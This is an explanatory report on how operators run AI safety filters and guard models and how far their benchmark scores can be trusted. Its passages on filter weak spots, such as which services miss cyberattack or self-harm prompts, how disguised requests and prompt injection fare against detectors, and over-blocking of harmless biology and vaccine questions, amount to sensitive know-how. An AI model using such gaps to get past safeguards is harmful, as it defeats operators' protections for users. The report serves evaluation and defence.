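# AI safety filters in use: how operators run them and how reliable they are

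## What a safety filter does and who looks after it

A safety filter is a program, separate from the AI model, that checks what goes into the model, what comes out, or both. It can stop material its owner does not want in the product, such as instructions for a weapon, encouragement of self-harm, or swearing. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI describes such filters as a long-standing main layer of defence for its own language models and those of others.

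A provider makes the AI model or the filter. An operator runs the product that people use and is responsible for the filter in it. Sometimes one company does both. Providers publish test scores for their filters, but someone still has to connect the filter to a product, configure it, monitor it on traffic that the tests did not contain, and update it.

### One request from start to finish

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the filter on Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud business rents out AI models. When someone types a question into a bank's chatbot, for example, the filter saves time by checking it against all the operator's active rules at once. If a rule matches, the user gets a message that the operator wrote in advance, and the service discards the model's work. If none matches, the filter checks the model's answer too. It can replace a bad answer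 with the prewritten message or mask only the sensitive part. An answer that passes reaches the application unchanged. The operator pays only for the first check if the filter blocks the question, but for both checks and the model's work if it blocks the answer.

The second check is needed because the first runs before the model has written an answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) points out that harm can first appear while the model is writing, either because an attack got past the input check or because the answer to a harmless request drifted into operational detail.

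Chatbots often show their answers piece by piece as the model produces them, which makes it harder to time a safety check. The filter that Lenin and colleagues built gives every token (a word or fragment of a word) a probability of being unsafe, so the product can cut an answer off in mid-sentence. On one high-end chip, checking 64 answers at once, it takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer. OpenAI's free checking service scores a streamed answer only once the whole answer exists, according to its guide, *Moderation*, so an operator that shows the text as it comes will learn of a problem after the user has read it.

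Text the user didn't write can also trigger a block. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. For agents (AI systems that operate other software), Microsoft offers two further checkpoints in preview, one on what the agent sends to a tool and one on what the tool returns.

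After a check, the product can do one of four things with the request:

- **Block.** The user gets a refusal or a stock message. The operator's own code has to produce it, because what arrives from the filter is a technical signal. In Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* a blocked question comes back as an error, and a blocked answer comes back as an apparently normal response with a field giving the content filter as the reason it stopped.
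- **Fallback.** A less capable model answers instead. When a classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic re-runs the request on one of its Opus models and tells the user so.
- **Flag.** The request goes ahead, and the filter records its verdict for a log or a human reviewer.
- **Pass.** Nothing happens. An outage can look the same from outside, since some filters let traffic through when they are down.

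### The filter and the model's own refusals

A chatbot with no filter will still refuse some requests because of its training, which *GLiGuard* (2026) describes as modifying the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A filter does not change the weights. Providers generally use both training and filters, expecting one to catch some of what the other misses.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an openly available input filter, notes that a team can update, calibrate and monitor a separate filter without changing the main model. This matters to operators because retraining a large model to fix its answers to one kind of question is a big job, and most operators could not do it anyway, since they rent the model.

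A block by a filter and a refusal by the model look much alike to the user, and they can look alike to the operator too. Anthropic returns the same stop reason, "refusal", whether a classifier blocked the request or the model itself declined. A second field identifies the classifier. An operator who counts refusals without checking that field can't tell which of the two caused a rise. OpenAI also warns that a model's appropriate refusal can trigger the filter, because the refusal discusses the harmful subject.

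### Kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a word list. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes one that blocks exact matches. The operator can enter up to 10,000 items of at most three words each, and AWS maintains a ready-made list of profanities. AWS also suggests listing competitors' names, so operators can use the filter for purposes other than safety. A word list is predictable, and the reason for each block is clear. But because it only matches strings, it passes harmful requests written in ordinary vocabulary and may block a nurse's question about an offensive word a patient used.

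A small classifier is a model that learns from examples people have labelled as acceptable or not. It learns what those examples have in common and is never given the rule itself, so changing the rule requires new examples and retraining. One such classifier is EthicalEye, which anyone can download. It has 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is tiny by current standards. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested it and 13 other open filters on 79,331 English texts. EthicalEye caught 92.3% of the profanity and 89.5% of the harassment, the best results of the fourteen, but only 18.6% of the violent content. Its usefulness would therefore differ greatly between a gaming forum and a crisis line.

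Guard models are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard established this approach in 2023. A current example is Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which NVIDIA made by further training a Google model with about 4 billion parameters. It takes a question, optionally with an image and an answer, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" for each side of the exchange. It can also list the violated categories.

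Some guard models also take the rule as input. With gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, the operator writes a policy in plain language and submits it with the text to classify, so the operator can change the rule by editing the policy. This approach takes more time and computing power, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses a small, fast classifier to pick out text that looks relevant and a slower reasoning model to judge only that text. Even so, the reasoning part took up to 16% of all the computing power in some recent launches.

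The last kind is a hosted moderation service, where the operator sends text over the internet and gets a verdict back. The service still runs a classifier or guard model of some sort, but someone other than the operator looks after it. OpenAI's service accepts text and images and returns, for each of 13 categories, a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1. Seven of the categories, including hate and sexual content involving minors, work only on text. If an operator sends only an image, the service returns a score of 0 for those seven without checking the image for them, so the zero can be mistaken for a pass.

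### Hits, misses and false alarms

Any check can be right in two ways and wrong in two. The figures that Harsh and colleagues give for Qwen Guard, a guard model from the Chinese company Alibaba, show all four, as shares of the whole test set:

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Text is harmful | 46.0% (hit) | 8.8% (miss) |
| Text is harmless | 20.9% (false alarm) | 24.4% (correct pass) |

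The usual measures are all calculated from these four cells. The **detection rate**, called recall in research papers, is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, here 46.0 out of 54.8, or 84%. The **false alarm rate**, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, here 20.9 out of 45.3, or 46%. **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 46.0 out of 66.9, or 69%. **Prevalence** is the share of all items that are harmful, here about 55%.

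A false alarm rate of 46% would make a chatbot unusable, so it matters where the harmless texts came from. They all came from a single collection of web text, which the researchers split into harmful and harmless using an automatic toxicity score with a cut-off in the middle, so many presumably scored close to the cut-off. On three sets of ordinary questions about images and documents, NVIDIA measured false alarm rates between 0.1% and 5.8% for its guard model. NVIDIA was testing its own product, and both the model and the much easier material differ from those behind the 46% figure. Even so, the gap suggests that a rate measured on one kind of text may not hold for another.

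Precision needs more care than the other measures because it depends on the traffic as well as on the filter. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *p* the prevalence, then

precision = *d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

If *d* and *f* stay fixed, precision falls as *p* falls. A test set that is more than half harmful will therefore overstate any filter's precision in use, since few products have such a high share of harmful traffic.

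Operators control a filter mainly through its **threshold**, the score above which the filter acts. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Qwen Guard's third label, "controversial", which sits between safe and unsafe, illustrates this trade-off. When Harsh and colleagues counted controversial texts as safe, the model's detection rate was 47% and its precision 89%. When they counted the same texts as unsafe, without changing the model, detection rose to 84% and precision fell to 69%.

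Products do not always label this setting clearly. Microsoft offers thresholds named Low, Medium and High. Low is the strictest because it flags content of low severity and above, while High flags only the most severe content. But Microsoft's table labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive", the opposite of what the descriptions beside those labels imply. An operator who relies on the labels could choose the strictest setting when they want the most lenient, or the reverse.

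### Who does what

How much of this work falls to the operator depends on who runs the filter, and there are three common arrangements.

Operators have the least to do when the provider runs the filter as part of the model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. The company decides what the filter blocks and when to change it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such change. The company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that most of the people affected would be harmless. It later rewrote the rules behind the classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 got the new filter without having to do anything.

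In Anthropic's own apps, the switch to an Opus model happens automatically, but companies that connect to the model through its programming interface must set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, Anthropic returns a response marked as successful with a stop reason, which their software must recognize and handle. On its Opus 5 models, Anthropic reroutes some higher-risk requests but blocks others outright, with no fallback.

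Under the second arrangement, the provider hosts the filter and the operator configures it. On Microsoft's platform, the operator chooses the risks to look for, the checkpoints, the threshold for each risk, and whether a detection blocks the text or adds a note to it. Only customers with Microsoft's approval may switch off detection of hate, sexual, violent or self-harm content. The provider also controls the classifier and can replace it. AWS applies its updates automatically and recommends that customers keep testing. OpenAI leaves more to the operator, since its moderation scores are signals and the operator's own code has to do any blocking. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model and that thresholds built on the scores may need recalibrating. How often that happens is hard to judge from outside. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which dates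 from June, still reports tests from the model's release in September 2024.

The third arrangement leaves nearly all the work to the operator, which downloads an open-weight guard model (one whose weights the maker has published) and runs it on its own machines. No provider can change this filter overnight, but none will repair it either. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator writes the policy and decides, in OpenAI's words, "how, if at all," to use the verdicts. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* covers writing policies and connecting the verdicts to a live system. NVIDIA tells developers that its model needs further testing on data from their own use case before deployment.

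Control can also pass further down, to the operator's customers. Slack, the workplace messaging service, uses language models from other companies, which Slack runs within its own cloud infrastructure. That makes it an operator. It lets the administrators of each customer choose among three settings for the content filters on its AI features:

- **Default** aims to block attacks on the system, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity.
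- **Maximum** adds a block on profiling employees, for instance by performance or by legally protected characteristics.
- **None** removes these content filters. Slack's other protections stay on, such as the screening of links for phishing, and so do the refusals trained into the model.

The looser setting is sensible to offer because a security team searching for information about an attack, or a personnel officer with a question about policy, may otherwise trigger the filter often. But an employee's experience of the filter then depends on decisions by the model's maker, Slack and the employer. The list of filtered features can also change. Slack's current guide lists its assistant Slackbot, search and workflow creation, while an earlier version also included drafting shared documents. It is unclear from the two versions whether the filter no longer covers that feature or the guide just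 stopped listing it.

Customer.io, which sells software for marketing messages, gives account administrators a similar choice, with settings that run from no filtering to strict (*Add guardrails to the content AI creates*, 2026). Filtering is off by default, so a customer that never opens the settings page has none of these filters, whereas Slack's are on by default.

### An invented chatbot

Real figures for a single product are scarce and seldom complete, so the calculations here use an invented example. A chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. Every request goes through a filter with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%.

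These assumptions are favorable to the filter. None of the fourteen filters that Harsh and colleagues tested had an overall detection rate above 84%, though the test used a harder mix of texts than most chatbots receive. The 1% is within the range NVIDIA reported for harmless material. The 0.1% is just a round number. Prevalence varies by product, and an operator starting out will usually not know its own.

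## What published test scores show

An operator choosing a filter usually begins with its published scores, but a single filter can have very different ones. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, compared sixteen filters, including their own, on several benchmarks, which are collections of labelled test items. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, scored 98.9% on one set of prompts and 53.7% on another. The model was the same both times, and only the test had changed. The table gives the scores of five of the filters, in percent, for judging prompts:

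| Test set | Llama Guard 3 | Microsoft's service | OpenAI's service | WildGuard | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.9 | 5.3 | 9.6 | 98.7 | 99.2 |
| XSTest | 88.4 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 92.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.1 | 80.6 | 79.0 | 72.0 | 77.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 77.0 | 31.7 | 12.1 | 88.7 | 86.1 |
| Aegis 2 | 76.4 | 46.3 | 36.2 | 80.8 | 83.7 |
| ExpGuardTest | 71.1 | 14.1 | 0.5 | 84.4 | 93.3 |
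| ToxicChat | 53.7 | 57.6 | 25.4 | 70.7 | 74.7 |

These are F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

Like precision, F1 depends on how much of the test is harmful. A filter that detects 90% of harmful items and flags 10% of harmless ones has an F1 of 90% if half the test is harmful, but only 64% if a tenth is. On a test with no harmless items, a filter could score 100% by flagging everything. An operator therefore learns more from separate detection and false alarm rates than from an F1 score.

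The tests also differ in content. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests for testing whether chatbots refuse them. XSTest tests for exaggerated caution, and ToxicChat tests for toxic content in real conversations between people and a chatbot. Llama Guard 3 got its lowest score on ToxicChat, which is probably the closest of these to what a chatbot receives. The ranking of the filters also changes from test to test. Microsoft's service scored slightly higher than Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's test set but more than 90 points lower on HarmBench.

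Filters often do well on tests by their own makers. WildGuard had the best score for prompts on WildGuardTest, and ExpGuard had the best on ExpGuardTest. OpenAI's service did not have the best score on OpenAI's set, but it scored far higher for prompts there than on any other set. One likely reason is that a team often builds its training data and its test in the same way. When Choi and colleagues retrained ExpGuard without their specialist material on finance, medicine and law, its score for prompts on ExpGuardTest fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, less than a point above WildGuard. But its score for answers fell only from 92.7% to 92.0%, still far above WildGuard's 77.4%, so training on material similar to the test does not explain the whole lead.

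### Who decided what counts as harmful

A test score measures agreement with the people or models that labelled the test. Three language models from different companies did the first round of labelling for ExpGuardTest, which has 2,275 items. Choi and colleagues kept an item only if at least two of the models put it in the same category. This removed 4.8% of the specialist material they had generated, and it probably made the test easier, because items the models disagree on are likely to be hard for a filter too.

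Some of the researchers had worked in banking, and they reviewed the models' labels on the finance items. Their agreement with the models was 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. But reviewing existing labels tends to produce more agreement than labeling from scratch, and no experts checked the medical and legal items.

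*TRACE* (2026), which introduces a benchmark with evidence for each verdict, points out that common benchmarks typically label a text only "safe" or "unsafe". An operator who disagrees with a label therefore can't see the reason for it, and a filter gets full credit even when it flags a text for the wrong reason.

The labels in a test follow a policy that may differ from the operator's. Choi and colleagues list a question about arbitrage betting (placing bets with several bookmakers to profit from differences in their odds) as one of their harmful examples. According to the accompanying explanation, this isn't always illegal, but many platforms forbid it. A bank might want its chatbot to refuse the question, while a sports website might want an answer. If a filter lets the question through, the test counts that as a miss for either operator.

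The problem is worse for filters that take a written policy as input. For consistency, *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which presents a rival guard model, tested gpt-oss-safeguard using the labelling standards from its own model's training data. The score therefore measures how well gpt-oss-safeguard applies those standards, and the filter could do better or worse with another operator's policy.

### BELLS-O, an independent comparison

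Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. None of the three researchers is a filter vendor. That matters because, as they note, an earlier comparison, the AI Guardrails Index, came from a vendor whose own products topped most of its categories.

Some of the 33 systems are specialized filters, and the others are general language models that the researchers asked whether a text was harmful. They ran 24 of the systems on 300 harmless prompts and 1,100 harmful ones, with the harmful prompts split evenly across 11 categories. The researchers wrote 300 of the harmful prompts themselves, took 420 from published datasets and generated 380 with a language model. Two of the researchers approved every prompt, and they left out borderline ones. Nearly all the prompts are in English, and most are short and direct.

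The table shows about half of the systems. The cost is for checking all 1,400 prompts one at a time.

| System (maker) | Kind | Detection rate, % | False alarm rate, % | Cost, US cents | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | specialized | 94.9 (93.4–96.1) | 0.0 (0.0–1.3) | 18 | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | general | 93.5 (91.9–94.9) | 0.3 (0.1–1.9) | 9 | 0.72 |
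| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | specialized | 93.1 (91.4–94.4) | 0.3 (0.1–1.9) | 18 | 0.19 |
| Ministral 3B (Mistral) | general | 92.9 (91.2–94.3) | 1.7 (0.7–3.8) | 4 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | general | 92.1 (90.3–93.5) | 0.9 (0.3–2.9) | 55 | 1.42 |
| Lakera Guard (Lakera) | specialized | 89.6 (87.7–91.3) | 20.3 (16.2–25.2) | free tier | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | general | 89.5 (87.6–91.2) | 0.3 (0.1–1.9) | 69 | 1.04 |
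| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI) | specialized | 89.0 (87.0–90.7) | 0.0 (0.0–1.3) | 11 | 0.51 |
| Moderation service (OpenAI) | specialized | 74.1 (71.4–76.6) | 2.3 (1.1–4.7) | free | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B (Meta) | specialized | 70.4 (67.6–73.0) | 2.0 (0.9–4.3) | 7 | 0.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | general | 64.6 (61.7–67.3) | 0.0 (0.0–1.3) | 15 | 0.68 |
| Text service (Microsoft) | specialized | 52.9 (50.0–55.8) | 1.7 (0.7–3.8) | not timed | not timed |
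| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | specialized | 18.3 (16.1–20.7) | 0.0 (0.0–1.3) | 3 | 0.03 |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, which show how much the choice of prompts could have shifted a result by chance. The researchers ran every system five times, except Microsoft's, which they ran once. Results barely changed between runs, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the small number of prompts.

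This matters most for false alarms. If a filter raises no false alarms on *n* harmless prompts, the upper end of its interval is about 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84), which is 1.3% for 300 prompts. At that rate, the filter on the invented chatbot would block about 13,000 harmless requests a day, so a zero in the table doesn't rule out many false alarms in use. To lower the upper end to 0.1%, a filter would have to pass about 3,800 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

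The harmless prompts were also much easier than the web texts that Harsh and colleagues used. Waibl and colleagues expect borderline prompts to raise the false alarm rates of both specialized filters and general models, but they did not measure this.

**Specialized filters and general models.** The top specialized filters and general models in the table are about equally accurate. Every system was tested on the same prompts, so the researchers could compare two systems by counting the harmful prompts that only one of them caught. Qwen3Guard caught 40 that gpt-oss-120b missed, and gpt-oss-120b caught 23 that Qwen3Guard missed. This difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Qwen3Guard also caught 29 that Granite Guardian missed, while Granite Guardian caught 9 that Qwen3Guard missed. That difference was significant, although the two detection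 rates are less than two percentage points apart.

The clearer difference is speed, with the typical specialized filter answering about five times as fast as the typical general model. Part of that gap exists because many of the specialized filters ran on the researchers' rented machine, and their times exclude network delay. Among systems reached over the internet, the specialized ones were still about three times as fast. Cost depends more on how the operator runs the filter. Checking the prompts one at a time cost twice as much with Qwen3Guard as with gpt-oss-120b, but checking them in large batches cut Qwen3Guard's cost from 18 cents to less than one cent.

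The case for general models is stronger when users disguise harmful requests to get them past a filter. On harmless requests written in the style of such attacks, general models had a median false alarm rate of 14.2%, compared with 50.4% for dedicated attack detectors. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the attacks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests, so it seems to react more to a request's form than to its content.

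The order reverses again for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read. A small dedicated detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% of these attacks with a false alarm rate of 0.3%, while the best general model caught 69.2%. The comparison is a little unfair to the general models, because the researchers prompted them to detect harm, not planted instructions.

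**Differences between categories.** Microsoft's service scored low overall but caught 93% of the sexual prompts and 90% of those about hate and self-harm. It caught only 7% of the prompts about cyberattacks and 13% of those about privacy. Much of the low score reflects the test's inclusion of topics outside the service's standard categories, which are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. An operator who wants to filter only those four could reasonably shortlist it, but it would not suit an operator worried about fraud.

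GPT-5.2 has the opposite weakness. It caught 99.8% of the cyberattack prompts but 66.6% of the self-harm prompts. The self-harm figure matters far more to a counselling service than the 89.5% average. However, each category has only 100 prompts, so the confidence interval for the self-harm figure runs from 57% to 75%.

**Settings.** How the "controversial" label is counted makes a large difference, as it did in the tests by Harsh and colleagues. Qwen3Guard's detection rate of 94.9% is based on counting the label as harmful. Counting it as safe would have lowered the rate to 82.3% and moved the filter from first place to seventeenth of 24. An operator who runs the filter on a different setting can therefore learn little from a published score.

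**Prompts and answers.** The researchers also built 1,300 prompt-and-answer pairs to test filters that check what the model writes. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 64.6% of harmful prompts and 92.1% of harmful answers. Ministral 3B also detected more harmful answers than prompts, but its false alarm rate was higher on answers, at 6.9% compared with 1.7%. An operator therefore needs a score for whichever the filter will check, prompts or answers. The scores on answers deserve somewhat less trust, because a language model wrote all the answers and the researchers checked only 200 of the 1,000 harmful ones by hand.

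A detection rate can hide a practical failure if it leaves out prompts that the filter didn't classify. The 61.9% rate for gpt-oss-20b, a small general model, excludes the 19.7% of prompts on which it gave no readable verdict, mostly because it refused to discuss them. The researchers call a filter that declines to classify a fifth of its traffic unusable, however accurate it is on the rest.

### Familiar and new prompts

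Most benchmarks are public, so a filter's maker may have trained it on the test items, deliberately or by accident, and the filter can then do well by remembering them. *GuardNet* (2026), a report on a new attack detector, describes a widely used detector, protectai-v2, that got a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data. The researchers treat this as evidence of memorization. Their own detector scored almost perfectly, but they disclose that some test data had leaked into its training. On 200 prompts that none of the detectors had seen, theirs scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

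*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), a larger study, tested ten guard models for the same problem, using 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the test. Qwen3Guard had the best accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. The margin of error on the new prompts is ±8.2 points, which is larger than Granite Guardian's drop but much smaller than Qwen3Guard's.

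Accuracy, the share of all prompts that a filter judges correctly, is hard to compare between the two sets because they contain different proportions of harmful prompts. About 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. A filter that let everything through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a fall of 31 points with no change in its behavior.

Young doesn't report detection rates for the two sets separately, but the study's totals narrow them down. Qwen3Guard must have detected about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so it did get worse at detecting harm. Llama Guard 3 8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but it detected about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones. The different mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the two sets could account for its entire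 loss. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B was the most stable by Young's measure, but it was not very accurate. It detected about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and correctly passed only 66% of the harmless ones.

Young infers that Qwen3Guard's score fell on the new prompts because it had trained on the public ones, but acknowledges that training on the test data "cannot be definitively proven" and that the new prompts may simply be of a different kind. Young also wrote the new prompts in styles that seemed likely to defeat the filters.

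BELLS-O is a useful check because it also contains both published prompts and prompts that the researchers wrote. Five guard models appear in both studies. The table shows Young's accuracy figures and the detection rates from Waibl and colleagues, all in percent.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Detection, published prompts | Detection, hand-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
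| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 97.9 | 91.0 |
| WildGuard | 87.1 | 41.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 96.0 | 87.0 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 91.5 | 78.9 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 22.4 | 14.3 |

All 24 systems in BELLS-O did worse on the hand-written prompts than on the published ones, typically by about 11 points. Familiarity with the published prompts may explain some of the drop, though the hand-written prompts may also have been harder. Qwen3Guard lost only 7 points in BELLS-O, compared with 57 in Young's study. If its good scores came mainly from memorizing public prompts, it should have done badly on the new prompts in both studies. More likely, Young's prompts were much harder, and Qwen3Guard handles plainly harmful requests well whether or not it has seen them before.

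A test can also favor a filter that wasn't trained on it. In an early version of BELLS-O, Ministral 3B detected about 97% of the harmful prompts and ranked first by a wide margin. This looked suspicious because a related Mistral model had written the 380 generated prompts. When the researchers had another model reword them, Ministral's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. They believe Ministral had been responding to traces of the related model's style. They also used Claude Haiku 4.5 to help select the generated prompts, and they can't rule out that this favored prompts that are easy for Claude models to classify. Both Claude models in the comparison did unusually well on the generated prompts.

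### What benchmarks are good for

Despite these problems, benchmarks are a cheap way to shorten a list of candidates. Running all 22 systems that the researchers timed through the BELLS-O prompts once would cost about $5, excluding labor. Testing on the operator's own traffic is more informative but takes much more work, because someone has to collect and label it.

The rough ranking of the filters is also more consistent than their scores. Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the larger Granite Guardian beat Nemotron and ShieldGemma in every column of the table above, including on the new prompts that all five handled badly. The order of the top three changes, so an operator could have used either study to identify those three but not to pick the best of them.

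Benchmark results are most convincing when they are bad. ShieldGemma 2B missed four out of five plainly harmful prompts, and there is little reason to expect it to do better on subtle ones. Lakera Guard, on its default policy, flagged a fifth of the harmless prompts even though the researchers had left out ambiguous ones. Young found that Nemotron answered the prompt instead of judging it in 13.6% of its responses, and the smaller Granite Guardian did so in 11.1%.

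Even a bad score may come from how the testers ran the filter. The detection rate of ThinkGuard, another guard model, rose 9 points between two rounds of BELLS-O testing about six months apart. The testers attribute the gain to a change in how they converted the model's output into verdicts. GPT-5.2's rate fell 4.3 points over the same period, and they could not find out why.

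## Testing on the traffic the product will receive

Even a good benchmark contains other people's text, and a filter may behave differently on the operator's own. **Distribution shift** is a difference between the data that someone tested a filter on and the data the filter meets in use. It takes three forms:

- **The mix of inputs changes.** A shop tests its chatbot's filter on short questions in English. It then opens a branch in Mexico, and customers start pasting in long email threads in Spanish. The definition of harm is the same as before, but the filter may have learned from few texts like these, so its detection rate and false alarm rate can both change.
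- **The prevalence changes.** A company opens its staff chatbot to the public, and a larger share of the requests is now harmful, though each type of request looks much as it did. The detection and false alarm rates hold steady, but there are more misses, and precision rises. Moving from a benchmark to a product usually has the opposite effect on precision.
- **The right verdict changes.** A question about the lethal dose of a common painkiller deserves an answer in a pharmacist's reference tool but not in a homework helper for teenagers. The filter gives the text the same score in both products, so with the same threshold it will be wrong in one of them.

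*Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction* (Rota, 2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a filtering problem in Rota's voice assistant, which answers patients' questions about vaccines from public-health documents. Microsoft's filter allowed questions about whether vaccines are safe or contain poisons. But when a user had heard that vaccines cause autism and asked whether this was true, the filter rejected the question before the model could answer. An operator might reasonably want to stop most chatbots from claiming that vaccines cause autism, but this assistant is meant to correct that claim.

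This is the developer's own account, and nobody else on the forum checked it. The cause is unclear because the account doesn't show which category the filter applied, and medical misinformation isn't one of the service's four standard categories. A Microsoft forum moderator replied that the filter is conservative by default and sometimes blocks safe requests.

### A detector trained on Reddit

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, followed a filter for text about self-harm from testing into use and then tried to repair it. The filter runs in IBM's OneShield, which *OneShield* (2025) describes as a collection of detectors that work with any language model.

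The researchers took 40,000 posts from two Reddit forums and set aside a tenth of them for testing. They counted every post from a forum about suicide as self-harm and every post from a forum for teenagers as harmless. On the test posts, the detector flagged 96.0% of the self-harm posts and 1.8% of the others. These figures may overstate how well it detects self-harm, since a detector could do well by learning to tell the two forums apart.

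The researchers then ran the detector on 20,000 entries from internal logs of prompts and model answers. Five people had labelled these entries, and the researchers kept only those that all five agreed on. The published percentages imply that 89 entries were harmful. The detector caught 32 of them, missed 57, and raised 74 false alarms.

Of the detector's 106 flags on the log entries, 74 were wrong, and Zhang and Ren say that false refusals make such filters almost unusable. The detector flagged only 0.37% of the harmless entries, a lower false alarm rate than on Reddit. Most of its flags were wrong because only about 0.4% of the log entries were harmful, compared with about half of the Reddit test. Even if the detector had performed exactly as well as on Reddit, this difference would have cut its precision from 98% to about 20%. But the rarity of harm can't explain why the detection rate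 fell from 96% to 36%, so the harmful texts themselves must have been different.

The researchers had two hypotheses about the difference. One was that machine-written text differs from human text even when it means the same thing. To test this, they had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts, and the detection rate fell to 69.9%. They concluded that the paraphrases kept the meaning, because more than 98% scored above 0.8 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original post. But in one of the two pairs they print, the paraphrase leaves out the writer's statement about feeling alone, and the pair still scores 0.91. The detection rate may therefore have fallen partly because some paraphrases lost content.

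The other hypothesis was that people use language models for far more subjects than the two forums cover. To deal with this, the researchers collected the detector's false alarms from the logs, removed duplicates, and added a selection to the training data under a third label, "neutral". They also trained a version with only two labels, in which these false alarms replaced the teenagers' posts. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

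| Detector | Accuracy on its Reddit-based test | Harmful log entries caught, of 89 | False alarms in the logs | Precision in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.2% | 32 | 74 | 30% |
| Retrained, three labels | 96.6% | 83 | 18 | 82% |
| Retrained, two labels | 97.4% | 85 | 28 | 75% |

The three detectors score almost the same on their own test sets, which for the retrained versions included some log entries. Each retrained version caught more than two and a half times as many harmful log entries as the original, but an operator who looked only at the test-set scores would have had no reason to replace the original.

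The size of the improvement is uncertain. Zhang and Ren don't say whether the log entries they used for retraining were separate from the 20,000 they used for testing, and any overlap would make the retrained detectors look more accurate than they are. The drop in misses is also surprising, because the examples they describe adding were harmless, and such examples mainly train a detector what not to flag.

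A final experiment, on two public benchmarks, gave high accuracy but low precision and detection. The researchers blame the benchmarks, partly because of poor labels. For example, one item labelled as self-harm is a request for ways to encourage a wife who wants to gain weight. The researchers may be right, but the detector may also still do badly on text unlike both Reddit and the company's logs.

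### When most traffic is harmless

Few public tests preserve the natural mix of harmful and harmless material. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) preserved it in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* by drawing 1,000 posts at random from the social network Bluesky, as part of a benchmark called ModerationBench. Because these are public social media posts, many with images, the rates below are not estimates for chatbot traffic.

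Human annotators flagged 2.4% of the random posts, according to the study's appendix (the main text gives 2.7%). Four openly available general models flagged many more of the same posts when the researchers gave them examples of past moderation decisions. They flagged 21% to 28% with typical examples of each kind of violation, and 33% to 55% with examples chosen for their similarity to the post in question. Many of the false alarms were posts that the models classified as rude.

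Written rules worked better for these models. Llama 4, a general model from Meta, flagged 49% of the random posts when given similar examples but only 6.7% when given Bluesky's full policy. An operator that uses a general model as a filter therefore needs to test the exact prompt it will use, because a different one can produce several times as many false alarms.

Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 11.5% of the random posts under its own policy, and only 9% of those flags were correct. It also flagged 15.3% of a separate set of posts from news organizations, universities and similar accounts, in which the annotators found nothing harmful. By comparison, it flagged 2.0% of the harmless prompts that Waibl and colleagues used. When given Bluesky's policy, it flagged 4.5% of the organizations' posts, which suggests that the mismatch between the two policies caused much of the problem.

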